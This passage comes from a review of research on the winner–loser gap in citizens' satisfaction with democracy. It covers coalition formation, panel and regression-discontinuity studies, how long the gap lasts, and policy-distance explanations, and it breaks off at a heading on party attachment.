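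People may also vote for a winning party that isn't the one they prefer, because their preferred party has no chance locally or because they want to pull a likely coalition in a certain direction. Singh (2014), in *Not all election winners are equal*, called these voters "non-optimal" winners and those who voted for the winning party they preferred "optimal" winners.

Singh summarizes results from dozens of democracies in *Voting for the winning party makes people happier with democracy*. Winners who had voted for a party other than the one they liked most or identified with were about as satisfied as losers. Winners who had voted for their preferred party were the most satisfied. The difference between these two groups of winners was smaller when Singh defined the preferred party as the one closest to the voter on the left–right scale. Part of the difference may have existed before the election,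 since voters who are unhappy with all the parties may be both more willing to vote for a party other than their preferred one and less satisfied with democracy.

Rich and Treece note that some supporters of Germany's CDU/CSU used to "loan" their list vote to the FDP to keep a favored coalition partner in parliament. Anyone who did so in 2013 counts as a list-vote loser, even though the CDU/CSU led the next government.

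### Election night and the coalition talks

Under proportional rules, voters can win or lose at two stages. Van der Meer and Steenvoorden's *Going back to the well* (2018) distinguishes winning an election, which brings representation, from winning the formation of a government, which brings policy. The two can be months apart, but most surveys take place soon after the election, and researchers later code people who voted for the parties that took office as winners.

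Otjes and Willumsen (2023), in *Winning & losing in coalition systems*, object that classifying voters by which parties later formed the government treats respondents as "fortune tellers". In Germany in 2017, the last interview took place 68 days after the election, but the new government took office only on day 171, after talks between a different combination of parties had failed. The study by Daoust and colleagues has the same problem in one of its seven surveys. In Lower Saxony in 2013, voting for a future government party raised satisfaction by 8 points, although that government took office only in December. Those voters must have been responding to the election result or to a coalition they expected.

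Otjes and Willumsen therefore sort voters by whether their party leaves government, enters it, stays in it or stays in opposition when the new government takes office. They expect satisfaction with democracy to change only among voters whose party leaves or enters. Comparing people interviewed before and after the government took office, they found a small and fragile drop among voters whose party left.

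Austria's 2024 election separated the vote from the formation of a government unusually clearly. The Freedom Party (FPÖ), a radical-right populist party, won the most votes for the first time, with 28.8 percent. All the other parties initially refused to govern with its leader, Herbert Kickl. Coalition talks among the conservative ÖVP, the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS collapsed in early January 2025. The FPÖ then negotiated with the ÖVP, but those talks failed too. In March, the ÖVP, the Social Democrats and NEOS agreed on a coalition.

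Partheymüller and Kritzinger (2026), in *When Populists Win but Are Excluded From Power*, surveyed the same panel of people during the campaign, just after the election and once the coalition had formed. After the election, 85 percent of FPÖ voters saw their party as the winner. After the coalition talks, only 21 percent still saw it as the winner, and 45 percent saw it as the loser. The share of FPÖ voters satisfied with democracy fell from 33 percent before the election to 29 percent after it, and then to 21 percent, the lowest figure for this group since the panel began in 2017.

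So feeling victorious did not make FPÖ voters more satisfied, which fits what Daoust and colleagues found. In the first stage, trust in the election itself mattered most. Voters who thought officials had run it honestly were less likely to become dissatisfied, while those with populist attitudes, such as hostility to elites, were slightly more likely to. After the coalition formed, voters who saw their party as the loser of the talks were about 15 percentage points more likely to turn from satisfied to dissatisfied than those who saw a partial win, though this estimate is uncertain. Voters were also more likely to become dissatisfied if they thought it unfair to leave out the largest party, or felt less bound to accept decisions that went against them.

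That last attitude is close to losers' consent, and here it helped to predict satisfaction. But the second-stage estimates are based on only 168 FPÖ voters who were still satisfied after the election. Exclusion is a plausible cause of the later decline, but other political events in the five months between the two interviews could also have caused it.

In Austria's 1999 election, the Social Democrats won the most votes, but the second-placed FPÖ entered government with the third-placed ÖVP. Parliamentary systems generally don't give the largest party a right to govern. Partheymüller and Kritzinger suggest that news reports calling it the winner encourage voters to expect such a right.

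### Losing without a vote

All these criteria classify people by how they voted, but governments also rule people who cannot vote. In 2023 about 14 percent of adults in Germany were foreign citizens without a vote in national elections. If the gap arises because people expect policies they like or dislike, it should also appear among these foreign citizens, since governments decide matters such as residence and naturalization.

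*Excluded but affected?* (Siegel and Mayer, 2026) uses yearly surveys of 2,390 citizens and 273 non-citizens in Germany from 2021 to 2024. It classifies citizens as winners or losers by their vote in the 2021 federal election, and non-citizens by the party they said they would have chosen. Citizens who had voted for a governing party were more satisfied with democracy than other citizens in all four years. Among non-citizens there was no significant gap. Satisfaction declined in both groups over the period, and among non-citizens it declined whether or not the party they favored was in office.

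This suggests that people need to take some part in an election to respond to its result as winners or losers. But 273 people is a small group, and naming a party in answer to a hypothetical question does not commit anyone to it. The coding is also flawed at the end of the period, because the FDP left the government in November 2024 and its voters were no longer winners by the government criterion when the last survey began in December.

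The results differed for German citizens who could have voted but stayed home. In the surveys that Rich and Treece analyzed, non-voters who preferred a losing party were less satisfied with democracy than people whose party had won, and this gap was larger than the one for non-voters who preferred a winning party. Those who preferred a losing party seem to have reacted as losers even though they had not voted. But unlike the non-citizens, they had chosen not to vote, and some may have stayed home because they were already dissatisfied.

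## What changes when a voter learns of winning or losing

A survey taken only after an election cannot separate the effect of the result from differences between winners and losers that already existed. Such differences are likely because a re-elected government's voters have already had years of policies they like, and because anti-establishment parties attract dissatisfied people and seldom govern.

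To isolate the effect of the result, some researchers interview the same people before and after an election. Others compare people who happened to be interviewed just before the news with people interviewed just after it. Both methods examine winners and losers separately, so they can also show which group changed.

### The same voters before and after

Blais and Gélineau (2007), in *Winning, Losing and Satisfaction with Democracy*, were among the first to measure the same people's satisfaction with democracy before and after an election. They used the 1997 Canadian election study, which interviewed 3,949 people during the campaign and 3,170 of them again after the vote. The governing Liberals won 155 of the 301 seats and stayed in office. People who went on to vote Liberal were already more satisfied during the campaign than those who went on to vote for other parties, so part of the gap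 after the election existed before it. Satisfaction then rose in every group, including losers and non-voters.

Blais and Gélineau compared people who had been equally satisfied with democracy during the campaign, and adjusted for other differences such as cynicism about politicians and opinions of the economy. Among people who had voted for the national winner, the winner in their own district or both, the predicted chance of being satisfied after the election was 79 percent. It was 71 percent for people who had lost both contests and 74 percent for non-voters. The election result therefore opened a gap of about 8 percentage points between winners and losers. Voting for the local winner mattered as much as voting for the national winner. Blais and Gélineau had not expected this, because the national contest decides who governs.

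They had also expected surprise to matter, with unexpected winners gaining the most satisfaction and disappointed losers losing the most. But losers who had given their party at least an even chance of winning were no more dissatisfied than losers who had expected defeat. Plescia later found that expectations do affect whether people feel they have won. The two results are compatible if that feeling has little to do with satisfaction with democracy, as the seven surveys from Canada, Germany and Spain suggested.

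Other panels also show satisfaction rising after elections. Kostelka and Blais, in *The Chicken and Egg Question*, cite increases in New Zealand in 1999, in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia in 2010 and in France's presidential election of 2012. The German case comes from Singh, Karakoç and Blais (2012), who found in *Differentiating winners* that a party's place in government mattered more to voters than its votes or seats. However, Otjes and Willumsen point out that the survey ended before a coalition had formed, so Singh, Karakoç and Blais had to treat the most likely coalition as the government.

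### Do winners rise or do losers fall?

Researchers disagree about how losing affects voters' satisfaction with democracy. Toshkov and Mazepus (2022) wrote in *Does the election winner-loser gap extend to subjective health and well-being* that it was still unclear whether the gap opens because winners become more satisfied, losers become less satisfied, or both. On this question they cited Esaiasson (2011), van der Meer and Steenvoorden, and Hansen, Klemmensen and Serritzlew (2019).

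*Losers lose more than winners win*, by Hansen and colleagues, concludes that losing an election lowers voters' satisfaction with democracy more than winning raises it. Anderson and colleagues had also emphasized losing in their 2005 book, which followed supporters of parties that moved in or out of power. They found that people who were used to winning became less content once their party lost office.

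Several panels suggest that winners' satisfaction changes more than losers'. Van der Meer and Steenvoorden followed Dutch voters through the 2012 election and found that the gap was considerably smaller before the vote than shortly after it. In *As time goes by, the same sentiments apply*, Nemčok and Wass (2021) report that a single defeat left losers about as satisfied as before. In the seven surveys from Canada, Germany and Spain, even opposition voters became slightly more satisfied, though they gained much less than voters whose party entered government.

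Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers compare losers with. Elections seem to make people more satisfied with democracy. Kostelka and Blais found in 24 panel studies that voting raises satisfaction, by an amount that depends on the type of election, the electoral system and the outcome. In *Why Elections Boost Citizens’ Satisfaction With Democracy*, Singh reached a similar conclusion using surveys that were under way when an election took place, panels from several countries and an experiment that varied what people read about elections. Satisfaction increased whether or not people's party had won. This seems to be mainly because elections made people expect a more responsive government and a chance to hold it to account for the economy.

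If an election raises everyone's satisfaction with democracy, losers can end up as satisfied as before even though losing itself made them less satisfied. Suppose, for illustration, that an election raises everyone's satisfaction by 3 points, winning adds another 4 and losing takes away 2. Winners then rise by 7 points and losers by 1. A researcher who compares losers with their own earlier answers will conclude that losing did no harm, while one who compares them with non-voters, who rose by 3, will conclude that losing lowered their satisfaction by 2 points. Canada in 1997 roughly fits this pattern, since losers became more satisfied but ended up 3 points below similar non-voters. Non-voters are an imperfect comparison group, though, because they differ from voters in many ways besides having neither won nor lost.

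For losers' consent, comparing losers' satisfaction with its past level is probably more useful than comparing it with winners' satisfaction. A democracy is in more danger if losers become alienated than if they gain confidence, but less than winners do.

### Whether the election was fair

Losing may also change people's opinion of the election itself. This is hard to study among voters, because those who distrust elections may vote for different parties in the first place. Candidates offer a better test, because some win or lose a seat by very few votes.

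Senninger, Bækgaard and Seeberg (2026), in *Unsuccessful Candidates Are More Concerned About Electoral Fairness Than Election Winners*, surveyed hundreds of candidates after a nationwide election in Denmark. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing candidates who narrowly won a seat with those who narrowly missed one. These two groups should be alike in experience, ability and views on democracy, so a difference in their later opinions probably comes from winning or losing.

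Candidates who narrowly lost scored 0.46 points higher than narrow winners on a five-point index of worry about the fairness of the election. That is about 0.6 standard deviations, a larger effect than most studies find on voters' satisfaction. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.82. The comparison also cannot show whether losing made candidates suspicious or winning reassured them. Candidates have far more at stake than voters, since the result decides whether they get a job they spent months seeking.

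Voters take cues from the politicians they support, so candidates' doubts may spread to them. Denmark is one of the world's most secure democracies, so if defeat makes candidates suspicious there, it probably does elsewhere too.

*Explaining partisan gaps in satisfaction with democracy after contentious elections* reports a panel survey of the 2020 election in the United States. The survey found the usual gap in satisfaction between winners and losers after the vote, and differences in how legitimate people thought the election was accounted for much of it. This kind of analysis cannot easily show whether doubts about the election made people dissatisfied or dissatisfied people came to doubt the election. The losing candidate was also telling his supporters that the vote had been stolen, which may have linked the two opinions more closely than usual.

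### The weeks after election night

Panel surveys usually question people once before an election and once after it, so they miss what happens in between. Bäckström (2025), in *Sore losers on election night*, studied the timing with 21 samples from the European Social Survey whose fieldwork overlapped with an election between 2004 and 2021. He dated each result to the day it became definite. For Italy in 2006, where about 24,000 votes out of 38 million separated the two sides, that was April 19, when the supreme court confirmed Romano Prodi's victory eight days after he had claimed it.

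He used a regression discontinuity design with a date as the threshold. The method fits one line to the answers people gave before the result and another to those they gave after it, then measures the gap between the lines on that date. If the first line reaches 6.0 on that day and the second starts at 6.4, the estimated effect is 0.4. The method fits lines because satisfaction may already be rising or falling before the news, and a simple comparison of averages would count that trend as part of the effect.

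The method assumes that the date of an interview is unrelated to the respondent's opinions, and that nothing else changed satisfaction at the same time. Researchers also have to choose how many days to include. A narrow window leaves few people to compare, while a wide one allows other events to affect the answers.

Bäckström found no sudden drop in satisfaction among losers, in any window from 16 to 100 days or among those interested in politics. Winners as a whole did not change significantly either. Only winners interested in politics became more satisfied at once, by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That increase disappeared when Bäckström moved the threshold up to ten days before or after the true date.

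He then followed the gap week by week. Where the government won re-election, its supporters were more satisfied than others before the result and remained so afterward. Where the government changed, supporters of the outgoing parties were still more satisfied for the first 30 days. That gap shrank over the first two weeks, and supporters of the new government became the more satisfied group only some weeks after the result.

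This reversal is some of the best evidence that having one's party in power affects satisfaction. If governing parties simply attracted contented people, their voters would be more satisfied whether or not those parties were in office.

Bäckström suggests that people gradually adjust their opinion of democracy as they read the news, listen to politicians they trust and talk to friends who voted the same way. He supports this with the finding that the gap between winners and losers grew much more among people who followed little political news, who may depend more on such cues. The gap also grew more among people far to the left or right, but that difference was not statistically significant.

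The weekly figures are less reliable than the test for a sudden jump. Each week's figures come from different people, and the set of countries with interviews differs between the first week and the fifth. Bäckström adjusted for each country's average satisfaction, but this does not rule out that some countries have larger gaps than others. He also classified most people by the party they felt closest to, not the one they had voted for, which could distort the results if some people moved toward the winning party after the election.

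Most of the 21 elections took place under proportional rules, so Bäckström warns that reactions may be faster in majoritarian systems, where the election result decides more. In Canada in 1997, satisfaction did jump immediately after the vote.

### Learning which parties will govern

Under proportional rules, voters often know how many people supported their party weeks before they know whether it will govern. Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy*, used this delay to separate two explanations of the gap. Winners may be satisfied because their party holds office, or because it is popular and they like knowing that many people share their views. Popular parties are more likely to govern, so researchers cannot separate the two explanations with an ordinary survey. If the first explanation is right, satisfaction should change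 when voters learn who will govern.

They searched 389 surveys from 57 countries for elections in which interviewing continued before and after the announcement of a new government that few people could have predicted. Only three qualified:

- Norway in 1997, where the Liberals, the Christian People's Party and the Center Party replaced a Labour government
- the Netherlands in 2012, where the liberal VVD and the Labour Party agreed to govern together
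- Iceland in 2017, where the Progressive Party, the Independence Party and the Left-Green Movement formed a coalition

Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues applied a regression discontinuity design to 2,037 winners and 2,628 losers, with the date of the announcement as the threshold. They estimated that satisfaction changed by −0.30 among winners (95 percent confidence interval −0.58 to −0.03) and by 0.05 among losers (−0.26 to 0.36). These changes are roughly in standard deviations because the answers were put on a common scale. They had expected satisfaction to jump among winners and drop among losers.

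The estimate for winners suggests that people became less satisfied with democracy when they learned that their party would govern. Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues call this estimate significant but in the wrong direction, and treat it as a failure to find the expected increase, not as evidence that winning disappoints people. In their abstract, they call the impact of winning or losing indistinguishable from zero, but their interval for winners excludes zero.

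But they had reason to distrust the drop. The main estimate uses only about six days of interviews before the announcement, and a line fitted to six days can easily slope the wrong way. Their graph also shows winners becoming more satisfied from about 20 days before the announcement. If the fitted line was still climbing steeply when the announcement came, ordinary answers afterward would look like a fall.

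The researchers considered whether voters had heard rumors and adjusted early, or had missed the news and adjusted late. To check, they repeated the analysis as if the announcement had come on each of the 30 days before and after the real date. Of the 60 estimates for winners, two were significant increases, five days before the announcement and fifteen days after it. Of the 60 for losers, one was a significant decrease, ten days after. Chance alone would likely produce about three significant results per group, and the dates for winners and losers did not match, so they concluded that neither rumors nor late news explained the result.

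The finding for losers is weaker than it sounds because, by the paper's own calculation, the study could reliably detect a change among them only if it was at least around half a standard deviation. The study cannot rule out a fall as large as the one among National voters in New Zealand, a quarter of a standard deviation, which is just inside its interval for losers. After the announcement, the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers was close to zero in Norway, about 0.2 standard deviations in the Netherlands and more than 0.5 in Iceland.

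If learning who would govern did not open Iceland's large gap, most of the gap probably existed already. It may have come from the popularity of the winning parties, or from satisfaction that some winners felt before the election. The first explanation would fit the finding by Tomic and colleagues that adjusting for party size shrinks the gap. In the Netherlands, the gap widened between the panel interviews before and shortly after the vote, so the election result may have mattered more there than the coalition agreement.

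Otjes and Willumsen compared voters' satisfaction with democracy before and after a new government took office, following eleven elections, including Norway's in 1997. They paired each person interviewed before with someone interviewed after who had the same or similar age, gender, education and vote, which gave 9,128 respondents. Satisfaction fell slightly among voters whose party left government, but the drop was significant in only eight of eighteen further checks. It did not rise among voters whose party entered government. The sample may understate the effect, because surveys end too soon to cover long negotiations. Almost all of these coalitions formed within about five weeks, and many voters had probably guessed the outcome.

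Bäckström finds evidence that the gap in satisfaction forms slowly, and a regression discontinuity design can detect a jump but not a slow change. Who governs may therefore affect satisfaction even when a study finds no effect on the day of an announcement. People may learn in a day who will govern but take weeks to change their minds about how democracy works.

The disputed US presidential election of 2000 seems consistent with the Norwegian, Dutch and Icelandic results. *The winner-loser satisfaction gap in the absence of a clear outcome* (Halliez and Thornton, 2023) compares Americans' answers from after the vote in 2000, when the winner was uncertain, with the same people's answers in 2002. Future winners and losers were about equally satisfied at first, and a gap appeared only once the outcome was clear.

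Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues object that this is one unusual election in one country, and that two years passed between the interviews. Those years included the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which George W. Bush's approval rose sharply. The two studies can still be reconciled. A gap that takes weeks or months to form would not show up around the date of the announcement but would be clear two years later. The American presidency is also a larger prize than a place in a Dutch or Norwegian cabinet, so losing it may have mattered more.

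### How long the gap lasts

Dahlberg and Linde (2017) questioned a panel of Swedes four times between the elections of 2010 and 2014 and found that the gap in satisfaction with democracy between winners and losers hardly changed. This suggests that losing has a lasting effect on how voters see the political system, rather than causing disappointment that fades as the next election approaches and gives them another chance.

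Loveless (2021), in *When You Win, Nothing Hurts*, tested this on a larger scale with 161,489 respondents to the European Social Survey. They were interviewed from a few weeks to more than four years after one of 92 elections in 27 countries. Winners were about 0.6 points more satisfied than losers on the 0-to-10 scale, or 0.4 after adjusting for other differences, including opinions of the economy. Winners remained significantly more satisfied for more than 1,750 days, and the time since the election had no significant effect on either group's satisfaction.

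Loveless concludes that election results may affect satisfaction with democracy less than researchers have assumed. He reasons that an effect of winning should wear off. He also looked at people whose party had joined or left the government between elections, and found no significant difference in their satisfaction. This is a useful test of whether it matters that a voter's party is in office, but it covers only 997 new winners and 685 new losers.

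A gap that opened within weeks of an election and lasted until the next one would also produce a flat line over four years. Loveless could not have seen the gap open, because only about 3 percent of his respondents answered within 60 days of an election. In Bäckström's samples, the gap reversed after changes of government, which would not have happened if winners were simply more contented people.

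Nemčok and Wass studied 199,207 responses from 31 countries in the same survey and divided the time between elections into five periods. The table gives the gap on the 0-to-10 scale, adjusted for age, gender, education and several features of each country.

| Part of the term | Gap between winners and losers |
|---|---|
| First eighth (about six months) | 0.53 |
| Next quarter | 0.77 |
| Middle quarter | 0.67 |
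| Following quarter | 0.77 |
| Last eighth (about six months) | 0.67 |

The gap is smallest just after the election, which is consistent with a gap that takes time to form. The small early gap may partly reflect the coding, because Nemčok and Wass counted people as winners if their party was in government on the day of the interview. During coalition talks, that is still the outgoing government. After the first months the gap fluctuates slightly but does not shrink steadily, and it is still there when the next campaign begins.

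Countries with very unpredictable governments are an exception to these averages. Nemčok and Wass used an index of how predictable a country's governments are, based on whether the same parties alternate in power in familiar combinations. Switzerland scores highest and Ukraine lowest, with Belgium near the middle. At Belgian or Swiss levels of predictability, the gap was steady throughout the term. Where governments were as unpredictable as in Ukraine, losers were, if anything, slightly more satisfied than winners just after the election. Winners then became more satisfied than losers, but the gap fluctuated for the rest of the term.

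Nemčok and Wass attribute this to uncertainty about who is winning. In such countries, new parties can enter government soon after they appear and coalitions often collapse between elections, so a losing voter may be on the winning side a year later. Most of the evidence that the gap is stable comes from Western Europe, and Nemčok and Wass caution against applying it to the less settled party systems of Central and Eastern Europe.

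## Distance from the government's policies

Daoust and colleagues found that the feeling of victory explains little of the winner–loser gap and suggested that voters respond to the prospect of policies they like. The policy account develops this idea in four steps, each open to an objection. People want government policy to be close to their own views. Parties in office move policy toward their own side. People who voted for other parties therefore expect to get less of what they want. People judge the political system by what it gives them, so losers are less satisfied with democracy than winners. Erhardt (2023), in *Political support through representation by the government*, calls this a utilitarian argument because it treats satisfaction as a response to benefits.

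### Objections to each step

Many people have no firm views on most policies. Stecker and Tausendpfund (2016), in *The Danish effect*, compared the opinions of 45,002 Europeans with the positions of 31 governments in 15 countries. People were less satisfied with democracy the further the government was from their views, but less so if they had little interest in politics. The least interested seemed no less satisfied when the government disagreed with them about environmental protection.

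People may also want a party that speaks for them more than they want particular policies. *When long-distance relationships don't work out* (van Egmond and colleagues, 2020) used European election surveys from 1989 to 2009 and found that people were less satisfied with democracy the further they felt from the party closest to them. This measure doesn't take into account which parties govern. But Hobolt, Hoerner and Rodon (2021), in *Having a say or getting your way?*, argue from cross-national surveys and an experiment that the benefit of having a like-minded party depends on whether that party can enact its policies.

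This research offers little direct evidence that parties in office move policy toward their own voters. Stecker and Tausendpfund had to use parties' positions as a "best available guess" at what governments do, because no comparative data on actual government policies exist. Kern and Baeten, in *Can policy incongruence explain the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy?*, treat it as an open question how much more European governments respond to winners than to losers. Coalition partners, courts and budgets limit what a party can do in office. If losers get nearly as much of what they want as winners do, policy can explain the gap only through what people expect.

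Nemčok and Wass attribute winners' contentment to the expectation that their party will keep its promises. But Ferland compared voters' distance from the outgoing government with their distance from the newly elected one, and found that distance from the outgoing government mattered more for satisfaction. People seem to respond more to policies they have lived under than to those they expect. This fits Bäckström's finding that supporters of the outgoing parties were still the more satisfied group in the first month after a change of government. It fits less well with the reversal some weeks later, when the new government could hardly have changed much.

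Expecting defeat may also lower people's confidence in the political system before an election. Erhardt followed a Dutch panel for 14 years and found that supporters of several parties lost confidence in the system during their government's last year, not only after it had left office. Erhardt suggests that they saw defeat coming. If so, surveys taken just before and just after an election will underestimate the gap. But these cabinets were in trouble, and their supporters may simply have disliked the quarrels.

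People also judge how decisions are made. *The Quality of Representation and Satisfaction with Democracy* (2016) criticizes earlier research for looking almost only at agreement on policy, although citizens also have preferences about how politicians should represent them. A voter who cared only about fair procedure would have no reason to rate democracy lower after losing a fair vote. Stecker and Tausendpfund point out that people in a clear minority have no legitimate claim to prevail over the majority, yet they do rate their democracy lower. They also found that people's opinion of the economy affected their satisfaction much more than distance from the government's policies did.

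### How researchers calculate distance

Researchers usually place voters and parties on a left–right scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Voters place themselves. The positions of parties come either from experts or from voters. If v is the voter's position and g the government's, the ideological distance between them is

D = |v − g|

The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a government two points to a voter's left is as distant as one two points to the right. Ideological congruence, the opposite of distance, is highest when D is zero. For a coalition, g is often the average position of the governing parties, weighted by their seats.

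Suppose a broad coalition consists of Social Democrats at position 3 with 40 seats, Liberals at 6 with 20 seats and Conservatives at 8 with 60 seats. Its position is (3 × 40 + 6 × 20 + 8 × 60) / 120 = 6. A Social Democratic voter at 3 is a winner but is three points from the government, while a voter at 5 whose centrist party stayed in opposition is a loser but is only one point away.

A simple equation shows what is at stake between the policy account and its rivals:

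satisfaction = a + wW − bD

Here W is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, a is a constant that is the same for everyone, b is the satisfaction lost with each point of distance, and w is the satisfaction a voter gains from having their party in office, apart from policy. If policy is the whole explanation, w is zero, and the centrist loser is more satisfied than the Social Democratic winner by 2b. The winner is more satisfied only if w is larger than 2b.

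Under one-party government, most winners are close to the government's policies and most losers are further away, so it is hard to separate the effect of winning from the effect of distance. Coalitions make this easier because they produce some winners who are far from the government's policies and some losers who are close to them.

### Nearby losers and distant winners

Kim (2009), in *Cross-National Analyses of Satisfaction with Democracy and Ideological Congruence*, studied this question using data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems. Loveless cites this work and later studies as finding that losers ideologically close to the government, whom he calls "quasi-winners", support the political system more than other losers do.

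A later study, *Satisfaction with Democracy and the Winner/Loser Debate* (Curini, Jou and Memoli, 2012), used the same surveys in 31 countries. It classified people by whether they had won or lost the current election and the previous one, and measured their distance from the government. Among people who had won both times, only those very close to the government were more satisfied with democracy. Losers who had won the previous election were less dissatisfied than other losers. The main results did not change when Curini, Jou and Memoli gave all the governing parties equal weight, or assumed that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance.

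Germany's grand coalitions, in which the two largest parties govern together, produce many distant winners. Campbell (2015), in *Winners, losers and the Grand Coalition*, analyzed the German General Social Surveys and found that winners continued to support the system after elections that ended in stalemate, but that their support depended on how close they were to the party they had voted for. This distance is different from D. The result fits Singh's finding that winners are more satisfied if they voted for the party they actually preferred. Campbell also found that the link between winning and satisfaction had not weakened in western Germany over 20 years. In the east, it was especially strong just after unification and then stabilized.

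These studies compare different people, whereas Erhardt compared the same people in different years. The Dutch panel surveyed about 6,000 people a year between 2007 and 2021, which gave 61,410 observations of 13,384 people. Four coalitions governed in that time, ranging from the center to the right. Erhardt tested whether a person is more satisfied with democracy in years when the government represents them better. Stable traits such as gender and upbringing cannot affect the result, and the models also adjust for changes that affected everyone in a given year.

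The table shows how much higher answers were, on scales from 0 to 10, when each kind of representation improved.

| Change in representation | Satisfaction with democracy | Trust in parliament, politicians and parties |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for a governing party at the last election | +0.10 | +0.24 |
| Would vote for a governing party now | +0.18 | +0.39 |
| Likes the governing parties 2 points more (0–10 scale) | +0.43 | +0.69 |
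| Is closer to the governing parties' positions by 0.2 | +0.06 | +0.11 |

The changes in the last two rows are roughly the differences between a government that includes the party a person would vote for and one that does not. All the estimates are statistically significant, but those for satisfaction are small. The estimate of 0.10 for past votes is a quarter of the gap that Loveless found across Europe after adjusting for other differences. It may be smaller partly because the Netherlands shares power widely, and partly because comparing the same people over time removes differences that existed before anyone won or lost.

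Liking the governing parties mattered about seven times as much as being close to their positions. This could mean that policy is a minor part of what voters respond to, or that liking a party is a better sign that its policies suit a voter than the distance researchers calculate.

Supporters of the right-wing liberal VVD provide a more direct test because their party led two successive governments. From 2012 to 2017 it governed with the Labor Party, whose economic program was very different. From 2017 to 2021 its partners were the Christian Democrats, the Christian Union and the social-liberal D66, which put the government closer to VVD voters. Their support for the political system was higher under the second coalition. By the usual definition they were winners throughout, so comparing winners with losers would have missed the change.

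### Voters who see their own side as closer

Distance is hard to measure without bias because voters tend to place parties they like closer to themselves than other people do. Suppose that two voters stand at 4 and the government at 6. One voted for a governing party and places the government at 5, while the other voted for the opposition and places it at 8. They report distances of one point and four points, although the true distance is two points for both. A researcher who used their reports would wrongly attribute their difference in satisfaction to policy.

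*How do voters perceive ideological congruence?* (Best and Seyis, 2021) found evidence of this pattern in the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, where winners saw the government as closer to themselves than losers did under every type of electoral system, especially majoritarian ones. Some of that closeness is real, since people tend to vote for parties that share their views. But if winning itself makes the government look closer, then adjusting for perceived distance removes part of the effect of winning and overstates how much of the gap policy distance explains. The study by van Egmond and colleagues, which relies on perceived distance, is open to a similar objection.

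One remedy is to give each party a single position for all voters. Erhardt took these positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on a range of issues, as did Stecker and Tausendpfund. Curini, Jou and Memoli repeated their analysis with expert ratings and got the same main results, because experts and the public placed parties similarly.

Experts and voters may use the same scale differently, and such mismatches add random error. Random error usually makes an effect look weaker than it is, so studies that use experts' ratings probably understate the importance of policy distance, while those that use voters' own perceptions probably overstate it.

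Voters can also move toward the parties they like. Someone who becomes more right-wing after a right-wing victory will appear well represented, even though the government did not move closer to them. Erhardt therefore repeated the analysis with the 1,450 people whose positions on all the issues had barely changed, and found similar results.

### Left and right or single issues

Two voters at the same point on the left–right scale may want the same taxes but disagree completely about the European Union. In *Multidimensional government-citizen congruence and satisfaction with democracy* (2016), Stecker and Tausendpfund therefore measured voters' distance from the government on five issues as well as on the left–right scale. Greater distance on redistribution, European integration or the left–right scale clearly lowered satisfaction with democracy. For same-sex marriage, immigration and environmental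 protection, the effects were smaller and less certain.

For European integration, the largest possible distance, between a voter wholly opposed and a government wholly in favor, lowered satisfaction with democracy by about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100. Loveless's estimate of the gap between winners and losers would be about four points on the same scale. If the effect is proportional to distance, a voter would have to be nearly half the integration scale away from the government to lose as much satisfaction over Europe as losers do on average. Few people are that far away on one issue, but several smaller disagreements can add up to the same loss.

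Erhardt's results for the Netherlands are similar. Distance on the left–right scale and on European integration was most strongly related to support for the system. Distance on redistribution and on the integration of immigrants mattered less, and distance on euthanasia did not matter. Specific issues therefore add to the left–right scale but do not replace it, and their importance probably depends on what a country is debating at the time.

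Agreeing with politicians' positions may not be enough to make people satisfied with democracy. Reher (2016), in *The effects of congruence in policy priorities on satisfaction with democracy*, argues that people also need to agree with politicians about which problems deserve attention. A voter who worries most about hospitals may feel neglected by a government that spends its term on constitutional reform, even if they agree with all of its positions.

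### What remains of the gap at equal distance

The evidence suggests that winners and losers differ in their satisfaction with democracy even when they are equally distant from the government's policies, so policy probably does not explain the whole gap. Estimates of the remaining gap are rough.

In Erhardt's estimates, people who intended to vote for a governing party were 0.18 points more satisfied with democracy. The gain in policy closeness that usually comes with having that party in government went with 0.06 points more satisfaction, a third of that difference. Erhardt estimated the two effects in separate models, so the 0.06 may include some satisfaction that comes from having one's party in office for other reasons. Error in the measure of distance has the opposite effect, making the 0.06 too low. The difference for past votes was smaller, at 0.10 points, and policy closeness would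 account for more than half of it.

Gärtner, Gavras and Schoen (2020), in *Up and Down With Voters' Democratic Support*, used panel data from Germany's 2017 election to try to separate the effect of policy from the pleasure of winning. Closeness to the government's policies raised people's support for democracy whether or not they had voted for a governing party. Like Daoust and colleagues, they found no sign that feeling like a winner explained the gap. This is good evidence that policy matters to losers too, but loyalty to a party and dislike of its opponents could also make winners more satisfied than losers who are equally close to the government.

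*Differentiating winners* contains some evidence that winning matters apart from policy. After the 2010 election in North Rhine-Westphalia, voters on the winning side also became more satisfied with democracy beyond their own state, where the state government decides much less. Singh, Karakoç and Blais concluded that the experience of winning has an effect of its own. The policy account can also explain part of this result, since Germany's state governments vote on federal laws in the upper chamber, and a change of government in North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest state, can block the federal government's plans.

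## Party attachment, dislike of opponents and emotion

Winners and losers who are equally far from the government's policies still differ in their satisfaction with democracy. One explanation is that people who support a party experience its defeat as their own, feel angry or dejected, and transfer those feelings to the political system. Tomic and colleagues draw on sports research, which finds that fans share the athletes' joy and frustration and mind a defeat most when it is to an old rival. Toshkov and Mazepus cite a study of the 2008 US presidential election in which testosterone fell among men who had voted for losing candidates but held steady among those who had voted for the winner.

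This account combines three causes that can work separately. A devoted Labour voter may mind losing to any party. Someone who isn't strongly attached to a party may still detest the one that takes office. Either voter may give more negative answers to any survey question just because they are in a low mood after the election.

If attachment to a party produces the gap between winners and losers, that gap should be widest among committed supporters. If dislike of the winner produces it, losers' satisfaction should depend on which rival won. If mood produces it, a low mood from any cause should make people less satisfied with democracy, and the gap should close when the mood lifts. The mood prediction looks doubtful, because Bäckström found that the gap takes weeks to form after a change of government, and other surveys show it lasting until the next election.

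Losers may also save face by blaming the rules, since concluding that the system is unfair lets them keep a good opinion of their own side. Tomic and colleagues compare them to fans of a team that keeps losing, who may turn against the sport. Voters can reason this way without being angry, and anger doesn't always lead them to think the other side won unfairly.

### Attachment to a party

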